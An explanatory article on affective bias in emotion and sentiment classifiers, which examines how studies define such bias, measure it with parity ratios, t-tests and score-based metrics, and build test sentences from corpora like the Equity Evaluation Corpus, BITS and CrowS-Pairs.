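# Affective bias in language technology: unequal emotion and sentiment predictions across social groups

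## What is affective bias, and how does it differ from social bias in general?

Affective bias is a systematic, unwarranted link between a social group and an emotion or sentiment, in the data or output of software that processes language. For example, a program has an affective bias if it regularly detects joy in sentences about men and fear in otherwise identical sentences about women. The subject is part of affective computing, the field that builds software to detect, predict or respond to human emotion. Companies use such software to track opinion about their products, and public health researchers use it to study loneliness and depression.

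### Sentiment, emotion and the programs that predict them

Sentiment analysis measures how positive or negative a piece of text is, a quality called valence. Early work dealt mostly with customer reviews (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*), and the output still takes the form of a review rating: positive, negative or neutral, a number of stars, or a score between 0 and 1. Emotion detection names the specific feeling, usually from a short fixed list, because negative feelings such as anger and fear call for different responses.

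The words in a sentence do not reliably show its emotion or sentiment. Mohammad gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. A program has to learn from examples what people take such sentences to express.

The system may then output an emotion class, such as anger, or an intensity, which is how strongly the text expresses that emotion. "Annoyed" and "furious" belong to the same class but differ in intensity. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) describes a 2018 competition in which systems scored each tweet from 0 (least) to 1 (most) for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence. More recent practice allows for several emotions in the same text. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in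 more than 30 languages where systems had to mark which of six emotions were present in a text and, in some of the languages, also grade each one from 0 to 3.

Since the late 2010s, developers have usually built these systems in two stages. First, a model learns the general patterns of a language by predicting words from their surroundings in a very large body of text. BERT, a Google model that dominated the field for some years, learned from Wikipedia (about 2.5 billion words) and 800 million words of books. The result is a pre-trained language model, not yet specialized for any task. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a few thousand sentences that people have labelled with emotions. Associations between groups and feelings can enter at either stage. Fine-tuning is optional for large language models, because developers can instruct them to name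 the emotion. The team that came first in 20 of the 28 languages in the main track of the 2025 competition combined five such models, including a version of ChatGPT, and fine-tuned two of them.

### The term and the driving example

Researchers tested for affective bias before they called it that. Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined 219 systems for differences by race and gender but referred only to "inappropriate biases". A group based at the University of Calicut in India brought the term into use. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) defined affective bias as unfair or biased associations of affect with underrepresented groups, or over-generalised beliefs about social groups, in textual documents. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy* (Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues, 2023), by the same first author, shifted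 the emphasis from documents to systems. It defined affective bias as a biased association of emotions or sentiments with underrepresented or protected groups that may lead software to produce unfavourable outcomes for them.

Both definitions equate "biased" with "unfair", which builds in a moral judgment that would be better made after the bias has been measured. Both are also mainly about disadvantaged groups, yet one of the associations that Kadan and colleagues report links fear to European Americans, so the 2023 definition is narrower than the 2023 results. "Systematic and unwarranted" is a more workable test. The link must recur, because one odd prediction proves little, and the text itself must give no grounds for it.

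Kadan and colleagues illustrate affective bias with predictions from classifiers they made by fine-tuning pre-trained models, including BERT, on about 10,000 labelled texts. The predicted emotion was joy for "Men know how to drive" but fear for "Women know how to drive". In other pairs, the emotion stayed the same and only the score changed. For example, "He eventually wants to become a doctor" received a joy score of 0.700, while the same sentence with "She" received 0.506.

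The two cases are related because both involve a shift in the classifier's scores. A classifier of this kind divides a total of 1 among its emotions and predicts the one with the largest share. If anger gets 0.5, fear 0.2, joy 0.1 and sadness 0.2, it predicts anger. Swapping the group term may shift these shares slightly without changing the predicted emotion, so a comparison of labels alone would miss the difference. The label changes only if the shift is large enough to give another emotion the largest share.

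Two cautions apply to the driving pair and to much similar research. First, the scores that Kadan and colleagues call intensities are the probabilities the classifier gives to labels. A lower joy score for the woman who wants to be a doctor means that joy was less clearly the best label, which is not quite the same as a milder joy. Second, the classifiers had four classes (anger, fear, joy and sadness) and no neutral option, so they had to give a wrong label to both driving sentences, neither of which expresses any feeling. A fear label therefore does not show that the classifier detected fear in a remark about driving. The pair does show that the choice of wrong label depended on the word "women".

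### Bias with and without emotion

Much of the research on social bias in language technology does not concern emotion. A standard example, repeated by Anoop K and colleagues, is an occupational stereotype in some word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a program represents the meanings of words: "father" is associated with "doctor" and "mother" with "nurse". Kadan and colleagues call this kind of bias affect-agnostic and distinguish it from affect-oriented bias, which they study. The two need separate tests, because a program can pass a test of whether it links "she" to the nurse rather than the physician and still label sentences about women as fearful.

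Still, the two overlap because many stereotypes are about emotion, such as the stereotypes that women are emotional and Black people are angry. Anoop K and colleagues use the "angry black woman" as an example of affective harm, their term for discrimination against a group through a particular emotion. According to social role theory, a psychological theory that Kadan and colleagues cite, occupational and emotional stereotypes have a common source, because people infer a group's character from the activities in which they usually see its members. On this view, seeing women look after children contributes to the beliefs that women are suited to such work and that they are emotional by nature.

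Emotional stereotypes have also persisted from older classifiers into large language models. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a study of large language models instructed to answer as people of various nationalities, found that the models tended to attribute anger and shame to men, and sadness and fear to women. However, the gender stereotypically associated with anger depends on race, as the stereotype of the angry Black woman shows. A test that compares only women with men could miss that stereotype altogether.

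The association of Muslims with violent words is harder to classify. Anoop K and colleagues count it as affective bias, and describe how GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, was given a sentence about two Muslims walking into a building and completed it with an armed attack. Violence is negative, but it is not an emotion. If negative valence is enough, nearly every insulting stereotype qualifies, and affective bias includes most of social bias. The concept is more useful where the output is a specific emotion or the task is explicitly to judge sentiment.

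### Who feels, who causes the feeling, who writes

A text can involve a group in several ways, which an emotion label does not distinguish. Mohammad's overview separates the sentiment of the speaker, the listener and people mentioned in the text. It also borrows a distinction from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, between the experiencer of an emotion and its stimulus, the person or event that evokes it. The roles that matter for affective bias are the person who feels the emotion, the person who causes it, and the writer.

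The woman is the angry person in "She feels angry", but in "She made me feel angry" she is the cause of the writer's anger. If a system gives "She feels angry" a higher anger score than "He feels angry", the difference fits the stereotype that women are emotional. A higher score for "She made me feel angry" than for "He made me feel angry" implies a different prejudice, that women are more provoking.

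Studies often mix sentences in which the group member feels an emotion with sentences in which that person causes it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated most of their test sentences from seven templates containing an emotion word, with 1,200 sentences for each. On a plain reading, the group member feels the emotion in four of the templates (for instance "I made her feel angry") and causes it in one. The other two, about a conversation with the person or events the person recounted, are hard to place. The statistical test for each system pooled sentences from all seven templates. If a system leaned one way when women feel the emotion and the other way when women cause it, the two tendencies would partly cancel in the average.

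It is also doubtful that the systems themselves distinguish between the roles. Those in the 2018 competition had to score the mental state of the person tweeting, but "She feels angry" does not state how its writer feels. Mohammad (2021) observes in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* that many systems capture only how emotional the language is, regardless of whose emotion it is, even when their stated purpose is different.

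The same ambiguity affects how researchers explain their results. In one example from Kadan and colleagues, "My man friend made me feel alarmed" got a fear score of 0.694, while the version with "woman" got 0.750 and the version with "queer" got 0.940. In these sentences the friend causes the fear. In another of their examples, "Roger feels fearful" scored 0.965 and "Jerome feels fearful" scored 0.865, and here the person named feels the fear. To explain the overall pattern, they connect high fear scores for European Americans with white people's fear of crime, which the group itself feels, and high fear scores for Muslims with Islamophobia, which other people feel towards the group. Either explanation may be correct, but the scores do not show who feels the fear. The driving example has the same problem, since the women driving could be afraid, or other people on the road could be afraid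 of them. The stereotype that women drive badly suggests the latter, but the label "fear" is compatible with both.

A system can treat writers from different groups unequally even when their texts don't mention any group. Anoop K and colleagues call this stylistic bias because it arises from how people write. They contrast it with descriptive bias, which arises from what a text says about people. Misreading minority dialects is one example of stylistic bias. Another is a hypothetical case from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, in which a customer support system prioritizes a call from an angry man over one from an equally angry woman. To detect this kind of bias, researchers need language produced by members of the different groups, because swapping "he" for "she" in a test sentence won't reveal it.

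### Differences and errors that are not affective bias

A system's output can differ between groups and still be accurate. Suppose women's posts on a forum about street harassment express more fear than men's. An accurate system would report that difference. Researchers therefore test for bias with matched pairs, which are sentences identical except for the group term. Because nothing else differed within a pair, Kiritchenko and Mohammad could hypothesize that a system should rate both sentences equally. Totals from real posts don't justify the same expectation, because the posts may differ in the emotion they express.

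Not every mistake is a bias. Mohammad's overview mentions the sentence "The pipeline hugged the state border", in which "hugged" has nothing to do with affection. A program that detects affection there is wrong, but its error doesn't involve any social group. If the classifier of Kadan and colleagues had predicted "fear" for both driving sentences, it would have been wrong both times but unbiased on that pair.

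The word "unwarranted" presupposes a standard for what a text does warrant, and in this field the standard is human opinion. Muhammad and colleagues define their target as the emotion that most people believe the speaker might have felt. They count an emotion as present if at least two annotators select it and the average rating exceeds 0.5. This is sensible because nobody can look up what the speaker really felt. But if the annotators share a stereotype, the stereotype becomes the correct answer, and a system can be biased precisely because it agrees with the labels. In the ethics sheet, Mohammad warns that majority voting over labels tends to capture the attitudes of the majority group.

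Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, avoid part of this problem. They took captions that annotators had already labeled with emotions, swapped or removed the gender, and kept the original labels for every version, on the premise that changing only the gender should not change the answer. They then checked whether the predictions of large language models changed. This method detects a model whose answers depend on the gender in the caption, but it does not detect stereotypes already present in the annotators' labels.

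## How is a difference in predicted emotion calculated?

Every measure of affective bias in a classifier starts from the numbers the classifier produces for a single sentence. The measures differ in which of those numbers they use, and a clear bias on one measure may not appear on another.

### From a sentence to a label and a score

Take again "He eventually wants to become a doctor" and one of the classifiers that Kadan and colleagues built. The pre-trained model turns the words into a long list of numbers. A final layer, which the researchers added, reduces that list to four raw numbers, one each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. A function called softmax then converts these into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all four:

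probability of joy = e^(raw joy) / (e^(raw anger) + e^(raw fear) + e^(raw joy) + e^(raw sadness))

Suppose the raw number is 2 for joy and 0 for each of the other emotions. Joy then gets 7.39 / 10.39, or 0.71, and the others get about 0.10 each. Joy is therefore the predicted class, and 0.71 is the prediction score. The real joy scores for this sentence were 0.700 with "He" and 0.506 with "She".

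The score leaves out the three smaller probabilities. In the "She" version these add up to 0.494, so joy has the highest probability however they are divided. The published score would be the same whether fear had nearly all of the 0.494, which would put the sentence very close to the label "fear", or each of the three had about 0.165, which would put it far from that label.

### Confidence in a label and strength of feeling

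Softmax makes each emotion's prediction score depend on the raw numbers for all the emotions, so the score is not an intensity, although Kadan and colleagues call it one. In the invented example above, if the raw number for fear rises from 0 to 1 while the one for joy stays at 2, the probability of joy falls from 0.71 to 0.61. In the same way, the lower joy score for the woman who wants to be a doctor may come from a higher raw number for fear, anger or sadness.

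The published scores also make little sense as strengths of feeling. "He feels ecstatic" received a joy score of 0.976, while "It is always the Christian people who think their films are the best" received 0.996. The two scores may come from different classifiers, but no sensible scale of joy would rank the remark about films above ecstasy. The scores are easier to understand as confidence in a label, since a classifier with only four labels could assign joy to the remark about films with higher confidence.

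Score differences in the two studies mean different things because the systems were trained differently. Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on texts from a part of the 2018 competition that dealt with grades of emotion intensity, but trained them only to predict which of four emotions each text expressed. The systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined were trained to predict the intensity itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate training set for each emotion. Such a system gives a sentence an anger score whatever other emotions the sentence expresses, and the scores for different emotions need not add up to 1. A difference of 0.03 between two of these anger scores is 3% of the scale from no anger to the most anger. The difference of 0.194 between the two doctor sentences comes from Kadan and colleagues' classifiers, so it can't be read as a share of an intensity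 scale.

### The demographic parity ratio

The simplest measure ignores scores and counts labels. For each emotion, the researcher finds the share of each group's sentences that received that label, and divides the lower share by the higher:

demographic parity ratio = lower share / higher share

A ratio of 1 means that both groups get the label equally often. If 40 of 100 sentences about men and 30 of the 100 matching sentences about women are labelled joy, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Kadan and colleagues count a ratio below 0.80 as biased.

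The doctor pair adds one joy label to each side, so its drop in score doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio could be a perfect 1 even if every pair showed such a drop.

The threshold of 0.80 comes from American employment law. Under federal guidelines of 1978, which *fairmodels* (2021) quotes, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), by Michael Feldman and colleagues, restated this rule as a test for classifiers, and Kadan and colleagues took the threshold from that paper. It is still used for hiring software, for instance in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

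Sources disagree about whether 0.80 is a suitable threshold. *fairmodels*, which describes a software tool for detecting bias, makes it the default and calls it a good guideline, but advises users to check whether their own case needs a different one. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects the rule as a test statistic even in employment law, where the appropriate test depends on the facts of the case. The threshold is a borrowed convention when applied to emotion labels, and is harder to justify there. The rule concerns who gets the benefit of being hired, but the label "sadness" is neither a benefit nor a selection, and nobody has shown that harm begins when one group gets it a fifth less often.

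The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the invented example, 40 sentences about men and 30 about women got the joy label, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the test. The other 60 sentences about men and 70 about women did not get the label, a ratio of 0.86, which passes.

In practice, the ratio is also unstable when few sentences get the label. Kadan and colleagues had 104 sentences for each of three religions. They published ratios rather than counts, but for their classifier based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the counts can be inferred from the ratios and the total of 104. The following counts reproduce eleven of the twelve published ratios to three decimal places and miss the twelfth by 0.002.

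| Predicted emotion | Christian | Jewish | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Fear | 68 | 67 | 77 |
| Joy | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Sadness | 15 | 14 | 7 |

For joy, the ratio between Christians and Muslims is 6 / 11, or 0.545, which looks like a severe bias. Labelling three more of the Christian sentences as joy would have raised it to 0.818, and the classifier would have passed. The gap for fear is larger, at nine sentences, but the classifier passes with a ratio of 0.883 because both counts are high.

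The joy result could also be chance. The strongest evidence of bias would be if five pairs gained the joy label when "Christian" became "Muslim" and none lost it. Even then, if gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way one time in sixteen, a probability of 0.0625, which is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a margin of error for the ratio, so researchers can report a range instead of a single figure. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

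Another limitation is that the ratio does not show which group got the label more often, because the higher share is always the denominator. The Christian sentences got fewer joy labels than the Muslim ones, but the ratio would still be 0.545 if the two groups' shares were swapped. The hiring study of 2026 avoids this by always dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by the privileged group's, so a value above 1 means the disadvantaged group has the higher rate.

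### The mean absolute difference

Measures based on scores pick up changes that leave the label alone. If a and b are the scores of the two sentences in a pair, and there are N pairs, then

mean absolute difference = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_N − b_N|) / N

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. For the doctor pair, the difference is 0.700 − 0.506, or 0.194. If a hypothetical second pair gave the woman 0.700 and the man 0.506, the mean would still be 0.194, although the two pairs favour opposite genders by the same amount. The measure shows how far scores move when the group term changes, but not in which direction. An erratic classifier, whose scores change widely whenever any word changes, would therefore have a high mean difference even if it favoured no group.

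Kadan and colleagues use Roger as a white name and Jerome as a Black one, but part of the gap between "Roger feels fearful" and "Jerome feels fearful" may be due to the particular names. A similar gap might appear between Roger and Ryan, which are both white names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad dealt with this by averaging the scores for twenty African American names and for twenty European American names before subtracting one average from the other. They kept the sign of each difference, which shows which group got the higher score.

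### The paired t-test

Keeping the sign makes it possible to ask whether the scores lean consistently towards one group. The paired t-test divides the mean signed difference by a measure of its uncertainty:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

A t-value far from zero gives a small p-value. The p-value is the probability of a mean difference at least this large if the true mean difference were zero. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

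Because the uncertainty is divided by √N, almost any consistent difference becomes significant with enough sentences. On sentences built from templates, the GPT-2 classifier's sadness scores for men and women differed by an average of only 0.011, but the difference was so consistent that p was 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹. Its anger scores for Christians and Muslims differed by more, 0.059, but p was 0.58 because the differences went in both directions. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring, relies on the ratio of selection rates because even minor differences between groups become significant with thousands of cases.

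The number of pairs depends partly on the researcher's choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over names and obtained 144 comparisons by race. Kadan and colleagues used the same collection of sentences without averaging over names and obtained 2,800. Many of the sentences are near-copies of each other, so the larger set does not provide twenty times as much independent evidence.

The more tests a study runs, the more results will look significant by chance. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each of 219 systems. At a cutoff of 0.05, about 22 would have come out significant even if every system had been unbiased. They therefore divided the cutoff by 438, which is called the Bonferroni correction, and used about 0.0001 instead. Kadan and colleagues report 176 p-values and kept the cutoff at 0.05, so chance alone would be expected to produce about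 nine significant results. Their smallest p-values are small enough that this doesn't matter, but those between 0.01 and 0.05 are less trustworthy.

A result that is not significant can also be misleading. Among the systems that predicted anger in the 2018 competition, those with no significant gender difference had larger gaps within pairs. The sentence about a woman scored higher by an average of 0.042 in some pairs, and the sentence about a man scored higher by an average of 0.043 in others. In the systems with a significant difference, the corresponding averages were all below 0.02. The first group passed the test because its larger gaps ran in both directions and cancelled out, so the p-values alone would make these systems look fairer than the others.

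### The average confidence score

Kadan and colleagues also use a measure based on the ratio of the two scores, with the groups in a fixed order:

average confidence score = mean of (1 − a / b)

A value of zero is supposed to mean no bias. A negative value means the first group has higher scores, and a positive value means the second group does. Unlike the mean absolute difference, this measure shows which group scores higher.

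Subtracting the ratio of the two groups' probabilities from 1 gives a score whose size depends on which group comes first. For the doctor pair, the score is 1 − 0.700 / 0.506, or −0.383, with "He" first, and 1 − 0.506 / 0.700, or +0.277, with "She" first. Swapping the groups should change only the sign. The formula is lopsided because a ratio can rise far above 1 but cannot fall below 0. In a classifier with four emotions, the winning probability is always at least 0.25, so a single pair can score from −3 to 0.75.

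Averaging over pairs does not remove the distortion. Suppose the doctor pair is combined with an imaginary pair in which the scores are swapped, so that the woman gets 0.700 and the man 0.506. The two pairs balance, but their average is (−0.383 + 0.277) / 2, or −0.053, which would count as a lean towards men. If women come first, the same two pairs appear to lean towards women. The measure overstates the scores of whichever group comes first, and the error grows as the scores vary more. Small negative values are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. The logarithm of the ratio would avoid the problem, since it gives 0.325 for the doctor pair in one order and −0.325 in the other.

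The original version of the formula, in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), did not have this fault. Nangia, Vania and colleagues used it to measure how strongly language models preferred a stereotyping sentence to a less stereotyping one. They always put the higher score on top of the fraction, whichever group the sentence mentioned. Their scores were sums of logarithms of probabilities, which are negative, so the higher score is the one closer to zero. Scores of −20 and −25, for example, give 1 − 20/25, or 0.2, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The fault arose when Kadan and colleagues applied the formula to positive probabilities and fixed the order by group.

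### Pairs that receive different labels

All three score-based measures have a problem when the two sentences in a pair get different labels, as with the driving pair (joy for men, fear for women). Kadan and colleagues define the score as the highest of the four emotion probabilities, so the difference for this pair is a joy score minus a fear score. If both scores were 0.60, the difference would be zero, even though the pair is one of the clearest examples of bias in the study.

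Kadan and colleagues report results for each emotion, but do not explain whether they count a pair like this one under joy, under fear or not at all. For sentences built from templates, the emotion word could determine the category. The driving sentences have no emotion word, and the crowd-written sentences they used have no correct emotion labels. The paper's examples of such pairs give the two labels but no scores, so readers cannot check how the pairs were counted. The journal version, *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models* (2024), has the same formulas. The score differences are therefore hardest to interpret for crowd-written sentences, where labels changed most often.

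The usual solution is to compare the probability of one chosen emotion, such as joy, in the men's and women's sentences, regardless of which emotion is most probable in each. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias and analysed 22 measures from them. Six of these compare versions of the same sentence, and all six use the probability of a fixed class. Repeating the comparison for each emotion in a four-emotion classifier gives four signed differences per pair, which always add up to zero because each sentence's probabilities add up to 1. A researcher can then see which emotions gained the probability that joy lost, which would also answer the open question about the doctor scores.

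### Ratios of error rates

The measures so far compare the classifier's outputs only with each other, so they don't require a correct answer. That works for matched pairs, but for real texts by different people, researchers need labels from human readers so they can compare how often the system is wrong for each group.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, did this for tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken in many African American communities, and in General American English (GAE). For anger, the two error rates are

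false positive rate = texts wrongly labelled angry / all texts without anger

false negative rate = angry texts that the system missed / all angry texts

Dividing each rate for AAVE by the same rate for GAE then gives a ratio. A false positive ratio of 2 means that the system wrongly detects anger twice as often in AAVE as in GAE. A ratio below 1 means that the rate is higher for GAE.

Like parity, a ratio doesn't show how large the underlying rates are. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the GAE tweets without anger and in 60% of the AAVE ones. Its ratio, 2.3, tied for the lowest of the four models compared. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest ratio, 2.8, but its average false positive rate was only 12%, so its gap between the dialects must be well below SpanEmo's 35 percentage points. GPT-4o mini is therefore the worst of the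 four by ratio, even though SpanEmo would wrongly mark far more people's tweets as angry. Reporting both rates along with their ratio lets readers compare models either way.

Error rates also depend on the cutoff score for reporting an emotion. SpanEmo scores each emotion separately, and Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if it scored at least 0.05. A higher cutoff would reduce false positives in both dialects but miss more emotions, and it could also change the ratios. Dorn and colleagues compared these ratios only for emotions that annotators had labeled as present in at least 60 tweets, because ratios based on few tweets are unreliable. The labels matter most, because the same prediction of anger can be correct according to one group of annotators and a false positive according to another. For the tweets with the most AAVE features, the study used only labels from African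 American annotators who speak the dialect.

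## Which test sentences are used, and how far can they be trusted?

A comparison of matched pairs is only as reliable as the sentences in them. Kadan and colleagues used the Equity Evaluation Corpus and BITS, which researchers generated from templates, and CrowS-Pairs, which paid members of the public wrote. The three collections often lead to different conclusions about the same classifier.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

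Kiritchenko and Mohammad built this corpus for the 2018 competition. It consists of 8,640 short English sentences from eleven templates, all of which have a gap for a person. Seven also have a gap for an emotion word, for example:

The conversation with [person] was [emotional situation word].

One matched pair from this template is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad".

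The [Person] slot can be filled in 60 ways. Twenty are paired phrases, such as "my son" and "my daughter", and forty are first names, such as Latoya, Jamel, Katie and Adam, with ten for each combination of race and gender. The emotion words come from Roget's Thesaurus. Twenty describe a state, such as "furious", and twenty describe a situation, such as "heartbreaking", with five of each kind for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each of the seven templates with an emotion word uses only one kind, so it yields 60 × 20, or 1,200, sentences. The other four templates, such as "[Person] has two children", contain no emotion word and add 60 sentences each.

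The teams in the competition ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what the sentences were for, so nobody could adjust a system to pass. Developers can do so now that Kiritchenko and Mohammad have published the corpus.

Some of the emotion words are doubtful examples of their categories. The list puts "funny" under joy and "serious" under sadness, although a person in a funny situation may not be joyful and a serious conversation may not be sad. This has little effect on comparisons within a pair, because both sentences contain the same word, but it matters more if a researcher treats the thesaurus category as the correct answer.

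### BITS

The Bias Identification Test in Sentiments (BITS) applies the same method to more groups. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) describes ten templates about disability. Five are neutral, such as "I have a [group] friend", and five contain an emotion word, such as "They were alarmed because of the neighbour with Visual Impairment". The paper gives the corpus size as 1,126 sentences in one place and 1,560 in another, and *Automated Ableism* (2023) describes a later version with 1,920.

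Kadan and colleagues used other parts of BITS, which cover gender and race. The gender part has 120 sentences each about men, women and non-binary people, and the race part has 72 pairs that compare African Americans with European Americans. BITS was their only source of sentences about non-binary people.

BITS can reveal less about simple tools than its number of templates suggests, because a new template mostly repeats the same measurement. Venkit and Wilson ran it on VADER, which scores a text with a word list and some rules. For each group of terms, four of the five neutral templates produced exactly the same average.

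The choice of terms also affects what counts as bias. "Depression" was among the disability terms that VADER scored most negatively, but it is also an ordinary word for sadness. The comparison terms include "presentable", which is mild praise. The meanings of these two words therefore justify some of the gap between their scores. Comparing "deaf" with "tall" is a cleaner test.

### CrowS-Pairs and its edited version

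Nangia and colleagues wanted more varied sentences than templates can supply. They paid workers in the United States to write a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. The workers then copied the sentence, replacing only the disadvantaged group with an advantaged one. Five other people checked each pair, and a pair passed if it got at least three of six votes, counting the writer's. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 passed. They cover nine kinds of bias, including race (516 pairs), gender (262) and religion (105).

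The pairs were meant to test language models for stereotypes, so they have no emotion labels. Many also differ in more than the group they mention. In one pair, African American people "are not very ambitious" while European American people "are very ambitious". The word "not" could change the predicted emotion by itself. Kadan and colleagues edited such pairs by hand. They split this one into two pairs, one with "not" in both sentences and one with it in neither. Such splitting probably explains why they had 566 pairs on race, 50 more than the original set.

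The edits make the collection a fairer test but its sentences less natural. In one of the study's most striking examples, a classifier predicted joy for "White people are very ambitious as a whole" and anger for the same sentence about Black people. The worker who wrote the original pair had said the opposite about Black people. Each original pair names two groups, but the edited set has 104 matching sentences for each of three religions, so Kadan and colleagues must have added versions in which, for example, a stereotype of Jews is applied to Muslims.

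| Collection | Source | Groups compared in the 2023 study | Size in the 2023 study | Emotion word in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Templates | Gender, race | 1,400 pairs on gender, 2,800 on race | Always |
| BITS | Templates | Gender (including non-binary), race | 120 sentences per gender, 72 pairs on race | Usually |
| CrowS-Pairs, edited | Paid members of the public | Gender, race, religion | 263 pairs on gender, 566 on race, 104 sentences per religion | Only by chance |

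### Versions in other languages

*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) extended the method of the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Simple translation would not have worked because German nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, and Spanish expresses some emotions with "to be" and others with "to have". After roughly a week of work on the process with native speakers, translation took only about four hours per language.

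The German and Japanese sentence pairs compare an ethnic minority with an unnamed majority, because people seldom mention that somebody belongs to the majority. One German pair has "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) in one sentence and "ihm" (him) in the other. This is more natural than naming both groups, but the sentences then differ both in the group they refer to and in whether they use a noun or a pronoun.

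CrowS-Pairs also exists in other languages. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) mentions a French translation from 2022, and *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) adapts the pairs for Dutch models. A different paper, also called *Bias Beyond English* (2025), used Google Translate to put 1,042 of the pairs into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai. The original has exactly 1,042 pairs for the four kinds of bias the translation covers (gender, race, nationality and religion), so the translation apparently included any faulty ones. The paper acknowledges that the American setting limits how well the pairs apply elsewhere. All these versions measure stereotypes in language models, so the four-language corpus of 2023 is more useful for studying emotion and sentiment.

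### Results that change with the wording

Seven emotional templates cover only a tiny share of the ways to mention a person and a feeling. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the choice of templates matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether a text is positive or negative, then ran it on those seven templates and on 40 rewordings that a small group of specialists had approved. One rewording changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation".

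Rewording the template changed the result of the t-test for gender in 13 of the 40 cases. A significant difference disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three, and reversed direction in one.

However, the direction of the difference varied less than its statistical significance. Sentences about men got significantly more positive scores in 28 of the 40 rewordings, while sentences about women did in only one. A small shift can move a result across the significance cutoff. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of bias.

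Results can depend much more on wording in tests of language models that have no specific task. With the template "[Person] is [trait]", Seshadri and colleagues found that a model associated about 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports findings consistent with these for a wider set of models.

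Both Seshadri and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in their four-language study, recommend testing more wordings. The spread of results across wordings then becomes part of the finding. A result from a single template is still defensible, because a system that scores men higher in one common phrasing does treat them differently in that phrasing. But a single template cannot show that a system is unbiased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues make the same point about all such tests, which can find the biases they are designed to detect but cannot rule out others.

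### What a first name signals

The Equity Evaluation Corpus has paired phrases for gender but indicates race only through first names, so every result about race from this corpus depends on the same forty names. Its seven emotional templates, with twenty emotion words each, give 140 contexts. Each context has ten pairs of phrases and twenty pairs of names, which is why the 2023 study has 1,400 pairs on gender and 2,800 on race.

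Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), who examined CrowS-Pairs and three other sets of test sentences in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, object that nobody has tested how reliably such names stand for a group, or whether the names in a pair are comparable. Names can signal social class. For example, an earlier Spanish version of a bias test kept the English name "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*). Names can also signal age, since Betsy and Nancy suggest an older woman than Courtney does. Some names on the list, such as Ebony, Jasmine and Frank, are also ordinary words with associations of their own.

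Name frequency also complicates these tests. Nangia and colleagues point out that "John" may be more common than "Shaniqua" in a model's training text, which may contain too few examples of a rare name for the model to represent it well. They expect the problem to be limited because models such as BERT split unusual names into pieces that also occur in similar names.

Averaging over many names, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, reduces the influence of any one name but doesn't remove the effect of a feature that the names share. If the African American names suggest a lower income than the European American ones, a system that is biased only against poor people will still fail the test for race. A woman called Lakisha is affected in the same way whatever the reason. Names can show that a system treats people unequally, but they are weaker evidence that race is the cause.

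Explicit terms such as "African American" avoid this problem. CrowS-Pairs contains both kinds of signal, but its writers took some names from their instructions. "Jamal", which appeared in an example there, occurs 17 times.

### Emotion words that settle the label

The test sentence "Roger feels fearful" names the emotion. A classifier that recognizes the word "fearful" will usually predict fear for any name, so two sentences that differ only in the name rarely get different labels. Kadan and colleagues say BITS revealed so little bias because it has few sentences and they contain explicit emotion words.

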